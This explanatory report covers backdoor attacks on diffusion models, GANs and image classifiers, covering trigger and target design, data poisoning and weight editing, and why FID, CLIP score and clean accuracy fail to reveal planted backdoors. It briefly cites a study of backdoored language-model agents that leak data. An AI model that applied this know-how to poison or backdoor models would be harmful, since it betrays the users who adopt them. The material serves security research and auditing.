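# Why backdoored image generators pass quality checks: measuring the utility and specificity of a backdoor

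## Image generators, backdoors and the attacker's two aims

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces new pictures from random noise, a text prompt or both. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in such a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The model makes ordinary pictures unless the trigger is present, in which case it produces the output the attacker wanted, called the target.

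According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the first backdoor in a neural network dates from 2013, when a researcher named Geigel hid a malicious payload in a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and used a specific input sequence to activate it. Much of the research that followed dealt with classifiers, models that assign an input to a category, which can be tested by counting their correct answers. Image generators have no correct answers to count, so people judge them by the quality and variety of their pictures, usually with an automatic score, and a generator with a backdoor can still get a normal score.

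### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current work on backdoored generators concerns diffusion models, the type behind Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. An older type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), turns noise into a picture in a single pass, while a diffusion model takes many small steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how one process gradually corrupts data into noise and the model learns the reverse process, which turns noise back into data.

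The corrupting half needs no learning. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps, each of which shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve. A shortcut gives the result after any number of steps t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as t grows. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the picture has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. By step 1,000, the picture's weight is below 0.01 and the picture is no longer recognisable.

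To train the network, a program randomly picks a picture, a step number and fresh noise, mixes them by the formula above, and gives the network the mixture and the step number. The network estimates the noise that was added. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise, and repeats the process.

To generate a picture, the program starts with an image-sized array of pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the array, and the program subtracts a fraction of that estimate, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little new noise. Over 1,000 steps the array becomes a picture, with coarse shapes appearing before fine detail.

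The simplest diffusion models, called unconditional, take only the starting noise as input. A text-to-image model also takes a prompt, which steers the denoising. An attacker can put a trigger in the noise or the prompt.

### Triggers and targets

In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) put the trigger in the starting noise. Their attack, BadDiffusion, produced among other things a backdoored generator of human faces. The trigger is a picture of eyeglasses that the attacker adds to the noise, and the target is one particular picture of a cat, which the researchers chose as a harmless stand-in for an image a real attacker might want. The generator makes a face from ordinary noise but makes the cat whenever the eyeglasses are present, whatever the rest of the noise looks like.

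The same program runs the model on clean inputs, which lack the trigger, and on triggered ones. It draws the starting values from a bell curve centred on zero for a clean input and on the trigger's pixel values for a triggered input. Every later step follows the usual procedure. This backdoor is entirely in the weights, so a user who reads the sampling code will find nothing odd in it.

The same three researchers later extended the method to text-to-image models in *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), which showed that a caption can carry the trigger. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing such attacks, distinguishes five kinds of target: a fixed image, a patch on an otherwise normal picture, an extra object, a swapped object (a cat where the prompt asked for a dog) and a change of style. The choice of score depends on the target, since a score that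 suits a fixed cat picture is no use when the target is any picture in the style of Picasso.

### The download-and-accept scenario

Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from a model that someone else has published. Chou and colleagues based their threat model on this practice. An attacker publishes a diffusion model in an online repository, with a description that names its training dataset. A user downloads the model. Before relying on it, the user samples images from it and computes quality scores against that dataset. The user accepts the model if the scores match or beat the advertised ones.

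The 2023 paper names Hugging Face as an example of the repository and supposes that the user has a subset of the clean training data, a fairly generous assumption about a typical downloader. The 2022 paper cites Waifu Diffusion, a third party's adaptation of Stable Diffusion, as evidence that people adopt models this way. It does not suggest that Waifu Diffusion has a backdoor.

The attacker also runs an acceptance test before release, both with and without the trigger. The triggered pictures must be close enough to the target, and the ordinary ones must be as good as the attacker will claim in the announcement. The user tests the model only without the trigger.

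The user's check is also weak because the attacker supplies the advertised score, a point that follows from the set-up although the paper does not dwell on it. If the attacker measures the backdoored model honestly and publishes the result, the user's check will reproduce it and show only that the publisher told the truth about picture quality. The check could still raise suspicion if the backdoor made the model noticeably worse than clean models of the same kind, but in the BadDiffusion experiments the backdoor often did not.

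Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, one of the three researchers, told the technology news site VentureBeat that if an attacker uploads such a model, users "won't be able to tell if a model has backdoors or not" by inspecting the quality of its images. Looking at samples is unlikely to expose a backdoor because random noise is very unlikely to contain the trigger. Other methods might still find one, and the research team tried some.

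Chen said that users may need to validate the authenticity of what they download, and that not many developers do. Validation would protect someone whose copy of a reputable model had been swapped in transit. It does little in the scenario above, where the file is authentic and its publisher is the attacker.

### Utility, and two meanings of specificity

Chou and colleagues give the attacker two aims. The first is high utility, which means the model should perform about as well as an untampered one while the backdoor is inactive. The second is high specificity, which means the model should do what the attacker designed it to do when the trigger activates the backdoor.

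Utility is measured against a baseline, and the baseline varies. A researcher usually has the clean model from which the attack started and can compare the two models' scores. The user in the scenario doesn't have the clean model and can only compare against the advertised figure. Papers also differ in how closely the two models must match. Lin and colleagues write utility as a mathematical objective that penalises any difference between the pictures the two models produce from the same prompt and noise. This is stricter than requiring equal average quality, because a backdoored model could turn a given piece of noise into quite a different face from the clean model's and still score just as well over thousands of faces.

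Specificity is the more confusing term because it has been used in two ways. In the 2022 paper, it describes what happens when the trigger is present, and the researchers measure it only on triggered inputs. VentureBeat explained it differently, writing that the model "will only generate the malicious output when provided with the trigger". The word "only" makes specificity about what happens when the trigger is absent.

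VentureBeat's reading of "specificity" is close to the statistical one. In medicine, the sensitivity of a test is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag. If we think of a backdoor as a detector for its own trigger, Chou and colleagues use "specificity" for what a statistician would call sensitivity.

A model can have one of the two properties without the other. A model that outputs the cat for every input has perfect specificity in the first sense and none in the second. Its utility would be terrible, so a quality check would catch it at once. A backdoor that fires by mistake on one clean input in a thousand is harder to detect. Its score on triggered inputs would look fine and its average quality would hardly change, so a paper that reported only those two numbers would not reveal the problem.

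Some researchers measure both how often the trigger works and how often the backdoor activates without it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a paper on backdoored language models, tested each model on 1,000 queries that contained the trigger and 5,000 general queries that did not. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration. With a one-word trigger, between 0.8% and 1.2% of the general queries also set off the backdoor, depending on the model. With a five-word trigger, 0.1% did. Longer triggers improved both rates.

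The diffusion literature has mostly settled on the first sense. Lin and colleagues' benchmark defines specificity as the backdoor's performance when the input contains the trigger. This report likewise uses specificity to mean how reliably the trigger produces the target. A false trigger occurs when an input without the full trigger activates the backdoor, and the false trigger rate is the share of such inputs that activate it.

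### Scores for clean images

The standard measure of utility is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It compares a large batch of generated pictures with a large batch of real ones. The pixels do not enter the comparison directly. An image-recognition network, Inception-v3, first converts each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features, and the FID compares the statistics of those lists:

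FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(C·Cᵣ)^½)

- m is the average feature list of the generated pictures, and mᵣ that of the real ones.
- ‖m − mᵣ‖² is the squared distance between the two averages. It grows when the generated pictures are, on the whole, of the wrong sort.
- C and Cᵣ are the covariance matrices of the generated and real pictures. They record how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
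- Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. The whole second term is zero when C and Cᵣ are equal. It grows when the generated pictures vary too little, too much or in the wrong ways.

With one feature instead of 2,048, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the two means plus the squared difference of the two standard deviations. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero means that the two sets of statistics are identical. The formula assumes that the features follow a multidimensional bell curve, so it ignores any differences that the means and covariances don't capture.

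Heusel and colleagues tested the FID by damaging photographs of faces in stages, using distortions such as noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls. The FID rose with each increase in damage. It also rose as they replaced a quarter, then half, then three quarters of the faces with unrelated photographs.

Those are large doses, but a false trigger may be rare. Suppose a generator is perfect except that it emits the attacker's target once in every thousand clean images. Its FID can be at most a thousandth of the average squared distance between the target's features and those of real pictures. An evaluator could easily mistake a change that small for ordinary variation between batches of samples.

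An FID figure also means little without its reference set and sample size. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for their model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, when they compared its output with the training images and 5.24 when they compared it with the test images. Sample size matters because an FID estimated from a finite batch is biased. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures per score, whereas the BadDiffusion experiments used 10,000. A user who wants to check an advertised figure therefore has to follow the advertiser's procedure.

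Users in the scenario may also compute the Inception Score, an older measure that uses the same recognition network. The score is high when the network classifies each picture confidently and the pictures spread over many classes. It doesn't compare the pictures with real images, and in tests by Heusel and colleagues it sometimes stayed flat or rose as the damage to the images increased.

Neither measure takes any account of a prompt. For text-to-image models researchers add the CLIP score, which estimates how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP is a model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to turn both into lists of numbers, so that an image and a fitting caption end up pointing in similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as

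CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c is the list for the text, v is the list for the image, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. In practice Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. Higher is better. They designed the score to grade captions for a given image; studies of generators turn it round and grade the image for a given prompt.

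One of their tests is relevant to backdoors that swap one object for another. They changed a single noun in true captions, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle", and checked which version scored higher for the photograph. The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good, but the scorer still got roughly one swap in eight wrong, even with the true caption available for comparison.

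### Scores for triggered images

If the target is a fixed picture, specificity is easy to measure with the mean square error (MSE), which is the squared difference between the output and the target at each pixel, averaged over all pixels. An MSE of zero means the output is an exact copy of the target. A low MSE therefore means the backdoor works well, even though low error usually indicates a healthy model. Chou and colleagues averaged the MSE over 10,000 samples of noise with the trigger added.

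They also computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows of the two pictures. A value of 1 means the pictures are identical and 0 means no similarity. SSIM and MSE can disagree, since brightening a whole picture evenly raises the MSE but leaves its shapes intact. In the BadDiffusion experiments, the two measures followed the same trend, so the MSE figures are enough to follow the argument.

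When the target is an object or a style, there is no single correct picture to subtract from the output. Researchers then report an attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that yield the target, as determined by a classifier or another AI model. They may also compute a CLIP score between the triggered picture and a text that describes the target. A high score here indicates a successful attack, whereas on clean prompts it indicates that the model has kept its utility.

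The evaluator needs the trigger to compute any of these, and also needs the exact target for MSE and SSIM. The researchers who planted the backdoor have both, but a user who downloaded the model can measure only utility because they have neither.

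## BadNets: a classifier that passes its accuracy test

Researchers working on image classifiers were the first to routinely judge backdoors by two numbers, one for clean inputs and one for triggered inputs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in networks that recognize handwritten digits and traffic signs, then measured how each network handled pictures with and without the trigger.

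In the main BadNets scenario, a user who can't afford to train a network pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) and the trainer sends back the weights. The user then measures accuracy on a validation set, which is labelled pictures kept out of training, and accepts the network if the accuracy reaches a threshold. The threshold might come from experience, a simpler model the user has trained, or a contract. This check is tougher than comparing a downloaded generator with its advertised score, because the user chooses the threshold and the attacker never sees the validation pictures, but those pictures contain no triggers.

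Because the architecture is fixed, the attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first without the user noticing the extra parts. The attacker must instead find weights that make a single network classify ordinary pictures correctly and misclassify pictures containing the trigger. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training data. They added the trigger to copies of some training pictures, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the mixture.

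### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of the digits 0 to 9. An honestly trained network classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every clean picture, so no clean picture could contain the trigger by chance, though photographs rarely have such a blank area.

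In the simplest attack, the trigger turned one chosen digit into another. The researchers tried all 90 pairs with the single-pixel trigger. In the paper's 2019 journal version, Gu, Liu and colleagues report that these networks misclassified between 0.45% and 0.67% of clean digits, compared with 0.5% for a network without a backdoor. The worst of the 90 made 17 more mistakes per 10,000 clean digits than the network without a backdoor, and the best made five fewer. The least successful attack turned a 1 into a 5 in 99.91% of cases when the trigger was present.

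A second attack made the network label each triggered digit as the next digit up, so that a triggered 3 was classified as a 4. This is more demanding because the network has to recognise the digit to give the attacker's answer. It gave that answer for more than 99% of triggered digits, and its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor.

The researchers also varied the share of poisoned pictures in the training set, using 10%, 33% and 50%. The attack already worked at 10%, and larger shares made the trigger more reliable but increased the error on clean digits.

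### Traffic signs

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of American roads for a more realistic test. The network had to find each sign and classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The attacker wanted the network to misclassify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

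| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow-square backdoor | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb backdoor | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower backdoor | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three backdoored networks would pass validation. That is fair for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb network lost 2.9 points of overall accuracy and would fail if the user's threshold were 88%. All three networks also became less accurate on clean speed-limit signs, and the bomb network lost 12 points there. A user who checked each class separately and knew how accurate an honest network could be would have had reason to investigate.

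The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a physical object can work as the trigger, as well as an edit to an image file.

In another version, the yellow square made the network give a random wrong answer for any type of sign, and accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%. The network without a backdoor scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on stickered ones, so a fair measure of the backdoor's effect has to allow for the eight points lost to the sticker alone.

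### Retraining for Swedish signs

In the last experiment, a user downloads a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes in the dataset. The user keeps the early layers, which detect visual features, and retrains the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The attacker has no access to this second round of training.

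The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs. A network that started from the American model without the backdoor scored 72.7%, so a user who compared the two on clean pictures would have preferred the backdoored one. On signs with the trigger, the backdoored network scored 61.6% and the other network 70.2%. The backdoor had survived, but it now lowered accuracy on those signs by only about nine points.

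Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor. They had found groups of neurons in the American network that activated only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights feeding those neurons before the user retrained the network. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network, which matches the 25% drop in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The network that beat the honest one on clean signs is therefore not the one that produced the 25% drop. Readers of similar claims should check that both numbers come from the same model.

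### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Later papers have mostly standardised the two measurements for attacks with a single target class:

Clean accuracy = clean test images classified correctly ÷ all clean test images

Attack success rate = triggered images assigned to the target class ÷ triggered images whose true class is not the target

The second formula counts only images whose true class differs from the target, a condition that *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) includes in its formal definition. An image already in the target class provides no evidence about the backdoor, because a clean model would assign it to that class anyway. Suppose a test set has ten classes of 1,000 images each, and an evaluator adds the trigger to all 10,000. A perfect classifier with no backdoor would still put 1,000 of them in the target class, which would look like a 10% success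 rate. Excluding those images lowers the rate to zero. The correction matters most for weak attacks. For a strong attack with a true rate of 90%, including the target-class images would raise the measured rate only to about 91%.

*DETOUR* (2026) applies the rule to object detection and does not count objects that already belong to the target class as successes. Shorter definitions often omit this condition. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test backdoor defences, divides the number of activations by the number of triggered inputs. The problem doesn't arise in the stop-sign attack, because only stop signs received the sticker.

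Even after excluding images that already belong to the target class, a clean model's attack success rate is rarely exactly zero, because the model makes ordinary mistakes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained classifiers on correct labels and then showed them triggered images. The classifiers labeled 0.1% of the trucks as deer and 6.1% of the dogs as cats. An attack that got 10% of dogs labeled as cats would therefore be a much weaker result than one that got 10% of trucks labeled as deer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) accounts for this by running the backdoored model and a clean one on the same triggered images and attributing only the difference to the backdoor.

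*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences on classifiers, uses the term robust accuracy for a third measure, the share of triggered images that the classifier still labels correctly. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate can add up to less than 100%, because the trigger may push an image into a class that is neither the correct one nor the target.

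### A test set of 10,000 images with no triggers

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images in ten classes. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, one network without a backdoor classifies 9,365 of them (93.65%) correctly. Suppose an attacker supplies a backdoored version that gets 9,345 right. The user would measure a clean accuracy of 93.45%, which is 0.2 points lower. When Dey and Islam trained the same poisoned network three times from different random starting points, its clean accuracy had a spread of ±0.35 points, or 35 images in 10,000, so a shortfall of 20 images would not stand out.

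The attacker's test uses the same 10,000 images but excludes the 1,000 that belong to the target class and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. If the classifier assigns 8,910 of these to the target class, the attack success rate is 99%. The user would measure the same 93.45% accuracy if that rate were zero, because the user's test contains none of the altered images. Adding a million more clean images would make the accuracy measurement more precise but would not reveal the backdoor.

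If the test set did include a few triggered images, they would barely change the measured accuracy. Each one can add at most one error, so ten would lower the accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it would take at least 100 to lower it by a full point.

Dey and Islam's results include an example of how little clean accuracy reveals about a network's response to a backdoor trigger. They tried to reproduce a published attack that uses a small, high-contrast patch as its trigger. Their network's clean accuracy was 89.94%, almost identical to the published 89.91%, but their attack success rate was 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%. This was a single run, so it doesn't settle how well the attack works in general.

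### Losses that an average hides

Overall accuracy can also hide worse performance on clean inputs, as it partly did with the speed-limit signs. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a test has C classes of equal size and one class loses δ points of accuracy, overall accuracy falls by only δ/C. With 100 classes, a 50-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by half a point, and gains in other classes can cancel out that loss.

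After a repair meant to remove the backdoor from a BadNets model with 100 classes, overall accuracy fell by 1.9 points, while accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. After a different repair of another backdoored model, overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points, although accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by about 25 points. These figures may not apply to backdoored models that haven't been repaired.

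Damage to rare classes is the easiest to miss. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attacker changed 48 training labels (0.5%) for a system that identifies vehicles by sound. The system then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by only about three points. This attack needs no trigger, and a table of accuracy by vehicle type would expose it.

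### Classifier results since BadNets

BadNets is now easy to defend against. Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 evaluations on combinations of attacks, defences, datasets, network designs and poison rates, and most of the defences removed the BadNets backdoor. Blended, a nearly as old attack that spreads a faint trigger over the whole picture, resisted the defences much better.

Newer attacks also need less poisoned data. The lowest poisoning rate in the BadNets digit experiments was 10%, while Wu and colleagues tested rates down to 0.1%. The experiments in *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) use 0.01%, which is five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

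The loss of clean accuracy depends on what the attacker can change. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that edits the weights directly. On CIFAR-10, one of its backdoored networks scored 97.3% on clean images, compared with 97.5% for the original. Dey and Islam studied an attacker who can change training labels but not the pictures. Flipping 3% of the labels gave an attack success rate of 99.7% with a faint striped trigger, but clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. A user who had a backdoor-free network for comparison could notice a three-point loss, but could not tell from it that a backdoor was the cause.

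Success rates vary more than the early results suggest. On a dataset of traffic signs with 43 classes, the weight-editing attack redirected only 70.8% to 75.0% of triggered images, depending on the network. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a success rate of 39.91% on a dataset of cars with 196 classes, for an attack that leaves the training labels correct. Both papers attribute the lower rates to the number of classes. That is plausible, but these datasets also differ from the easier ones in other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate the causes. A success rate of 40% can still be dangerous if the attacker can try more than once.

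Most of the evidence comes from small images. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a larger and harder set of photographs. Names for the measurements also differ between papers. *BadBone* (2026) uses "utility" for a classifier's clean accuracy and "effectiveness" for its attack success rate. *The Eminence in Shadow* reports an "accuracy drop" calculated as the backdoored model's accuracy minus the clean model's, so a higher "drop" means less damage.

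The largest collection of backdoored models comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme built 19,264 models for its tests and put trojans in about half of them, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The test team tried to make every model as accurate as possible and kept those that missed its accuracy criteria out of the main collection. Thousands of backdoored models therefore met an accuracy standard, but because the team selected them for accuracy, their number doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed at the first attempt.

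The accuracy standard helped distinguish backdoored networks from badly trained ones, since both can keep misreading one kind of input. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often mistook ordinary errors for trojans.

### What changes when the model makes pictures

All of these measurements rely on labels. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, an evaluator can count the error. With an honest network for comparison, the evaluator can also list every picture that the honest network got right and the backdoored one got wrong. In the 10,000-image example, the net loss of 20 might consist of 180 new mistakes and 160 corrections. The evaluator could check whether the 180 mistakes had anything in common.

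An unconditional image generator has no such list, because no particular face is the correct output for a particular piece of noise. Evaluators therefore measure utility as the distance between the distributions of generated and real pictures, which FID estimates. A drop of 0.2 points in accuracy on 10,000 images means 20 fewer correct answers, but a rise of 0.2 in FID does not correspond to any number of bad pictures. The rise could come from a slight change in all of them or a larger change in a few, and the evaluator cannot tell from the score alone which pictures to inspect.

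A prompt partly determines what counts as a correct picture. If it asks for a dog on a beach, an evaluator can count a picture without a dog as a failure, but many different pictures would satisfy the request. Models that answer questions about pictures in free text raise a similar difficulty. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes a backdoor in such a model in the same two parts, normal behaviour on clean inputs and the attacker's chosen behaviour on triggered ones. *FreqDoor* (2026) uses the original model as its standard of normal behaviour, so utility means preserving that model's responses to clean images.

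Attack success is also measured differently. For a classifier, the attack succeeds when the output label equals the target label. For a generator, the test depends on the kind of target. If the target is one exact picture, a clean generator will almost never produce it by accident, so there is hardly any background rate to subtract. If the target is a style or an object, such as a cat, a clean generator will sometimes produce it anyway, and the program that judges the pictures will sometimes detect it when it isn't there. The evaluator should therefore measure the background rate by running the clean model on the same triggered prompts, and should leave out prompts that already ask for the target, for the same reason that classifier tests leave out images from the target class.

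## A backdoored GAN and why sampling its outputs does not expose it

In a GAN, the older type of image generator, two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

An attacker can pick one list of numbers as the trigger and train the generator to turn it into the target. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, built backdoors of this kind, then tried to find them by inspecting the pictures and the weights. In their scenario, which resembles the download-and-accept one, a company without the data, hardware or skill to train a generator takes one from a third party. Training StyleGAN, a well-known generator of human faces, takes more than 41 days on one Tesla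 V100 graphics processor. Rawat and colleagues added a backdoor to an already trained StyleGAN in less than a day on the same type of processor.

A trigger that never comes up in ordinary use can still do damage if an insider feeds it to the model, or if the attacker can predict the random numbers the company will use. Rawat and colleagues argue that disclosing the backdoor might be enough to cause damage. A company that learned its generator could produce an illegal picture would probably have to withdraw the generator and then check everything it had built with the output.

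### Target fidelity and attack stealth

Rawat and colleagues call the attacker's two objectives target fidelity and attack stealth. Target fidelity means that trigger inputs produce target pictures, which is the same as specificity. Attack stealth means that ordinary inputs produce pictures with the same distribution as the normal data. It is close to utility, except that it compares the pictures with real data rather than with an untampered model's pictures.

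The attacker trains the generator to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = stealth loss + λ × fidelity loss

The fidelity loss is the squared distance between the target and the picture that the generator makes from the trigger. The weight λ sets how much this matters compared with stealth. The stealth loss differs between the three attacks in the paper:

- TrAIL trains a new generator from scratch and uses the normal GAN loss for stealth.
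- ReD retrains an existing generator and penalises any difference between its pictures and those the original made from the same noise.
- ReX uses the same penalty but leaves the original weights alone. It adds extra units next to them and trains only the additions.

*BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack that used no such formula and instead trained one generator against two discriminators. One compared pictures from clean noise with normal data, and the other compared pictures from triggered noise with target data. The trigger was a value of −100 in the last position of the noise list. No user would ever draw that value, because the noise comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

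Given clean noise, the BAAAN generators had an FID 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's on MNIST digits, 1.25% better on CIFAR-10 and about 2% better on faces. In these tests the target was a subset of the normal data, such as the digits 0 to 4 or female faces. If the generators produced a few target images from clean noise, those images would not look out of place, because a clean GAN produces such images too.

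Salem and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 generator to make handwritten digits when triggered, a target unlike its normal data. It scored 8.7 on clean noise, which they describe as 1.6% worse than a clean GAN. The CIFAR-10 generator in the first set of tests got the same score, but they describe it as 1.25% better. The two percentages cannot refer to the same clean score, so changes this small are probably not much evidence about the backdoor.

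### Two propositions about where a trigger can hide

Rawat and colleagues' first proposition gives conditions an attacker must meet. There must be at least as many possible triggers as possible targets, because each input produces only one picture. If the targets do not overlap with the normal data, the set of triggers must also have zero probability under ordinary sampling. Otherwise, a nonzero share of ordinary pictures would be targets, and their distribution would no longer match the normal data.

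When numbers come from a continuous bell curve, every exact list has zero probability, even though each draw produces one. An attacker can therefore use an ordinary-looking list as the trigger. There can even be infinitely many triggers. In one experiment, the first 50 of 100 numbers were zero and the other 50 were random, and ordinary sampling has zero probability of producing 50 exact zeros.

The second proposition concerns the detection probability, meaning the chance that an ordinary input gives a picture outside the normal data. It is greater than zero if four conditions hold:

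- The triggers lie within the support of the ordinary noise, so ordinary sampling can land as close to them as one likes.
- Every target differs from every normal picture by at least some fixed distance.
- The generator is continuous, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the picture.
- The generator turns every trigger into a target.

Because the network is continuous, inputs close enough to a trigger must produce pictures close to the target, and pictures that close to the target lie outside the normal data. Ordinary noise has some chance of landing in that neighbourhood, however small it is, even when the exact trigger has zero probability. Under these conditions, a backdoor with perfect fidelity cannot also have perfect stealth.

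An attacker could avoid the problem by breaking one of the conditions, such as continuity. A program could check whether the input is a trigger and, if so, pass it to a second, hidden generator. This abrupt switch makes the generator discontinuous, so the probability of finding the backdoor by sampling can be exactly zero. But anyone who can inspect the model's structure would see the extra branch.

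The proposition does not specify the size of the detection probability. Rawat and colleagues give an example in which the backdoor also affects every list whose numbers are all positive. Each number is positive half the time, so the probability that all d numbers in a list are positive is 2⁻ᵈ. With 128 numbers, a common length, that is about 3 in 10³⁹. A machine that made a billion pictures a second would take about 10²² years, on average, to produce one from such a list.

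A picture outside the normal data does not necessarily look like the target. When the input is near the trigger, the output may be a blend of normal data and the target, and an inspector could mistake it for one of the malformed pictures that GANs sometimes make even without a backdoor.

### Tests on two GANs and a VAE

Rawat and colleagues tested the attacks on small GANs for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on a variational autoencoder (VAE) for MNIST. A VAE is a generator that learns by compressing and reconstructing pictures, without a discriminator. All three models start from 100 random numbers. The target was an icon of a devil's face, which looks nothing like the digits or the photographs. The main results are averages over five triggers drawn from ordinary noise.

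They measured specificity by target distortion, the squared difference between the triggered picture and the target, summed over all pixels. The MSE is the average over pixels, so for an MNIST picture, which has 784 pixels, a distortion of 0.407 corresponds to an MSE of about 0.0005. The last column of the table gives the squared distance from the target to the nearest of a million ordinary pictures.

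| Generator | FID | Inception Score | Target distortion | Nearest of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST GAN**, clean | 7.7 | 2.52 | – | 1,820 |
| BAAAN | 9.7 | 2.40 | 0.143 | 1,824 |
| TrAIL | 7.9 | 2.41 | 0.156 | 882 |
| ReD | 7.0 | 2.51 | 0.008 | 1,814 |
| ReX | 7.0 | 2.49 | 0.407 | 1,814 |
| **MNIST VAE**, clean | 35.8 | 2.62 | – | 1,757 |
| TrAIL | 36.4 | 2.63 | 1.996 | 1,792 |
| ReD | 36.5 | 2.63 | 0.042 | 1,760 |
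| ReX | 35.8 | 2.62 | 0.509 | 1,757 |
| **CIFAR-10 GAN**, clean | 51.4 | 5.08 | – | 1,078 |
| BAAAN | 54.3 | 4.98 | 1.023 | 337 |
| TrAIL | 53.6 | 5.12 | 2.261 | 857 |
| ReD | 51.5 | 5.09 | 0.003 | 1,069 |
| ReX | 51.6 | 5.05 | 0.003 | 1,078 |

All the attacks reproduced the devil's face closely. The researchers stopped training based on a distortion threshold, so the exact distortion values partly reflect the threshold they chose.

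Rawat and colleagues conclude that FID and Inception Score did not get noticeably worse, and that BAAAN's scores were only marginally poorer. This conclusion is fair for ReD and ReX. But BAAAN raised the FID by 27% on MNIST and by almost 6% on CIFAR-10, and a user who knew the clean model's score might well have questioned the increase.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much FID varies by chance. They trained the same image generator 25 times, changing only the random numbers, and scored each copy on ten sets of samples. Fresh samples from one copy gave FIDs with a standard deviation of about 0.4% of the average, and the 25 copies differed by about 1.3%. They recommend treating any gap below 1.3% as inconclusive. On CIFAR-10, ReD and ReX changed FID by 0.2% and 0.4%, well below that threshold. TrAIL changed it by 4.2%, which is above the threshold.

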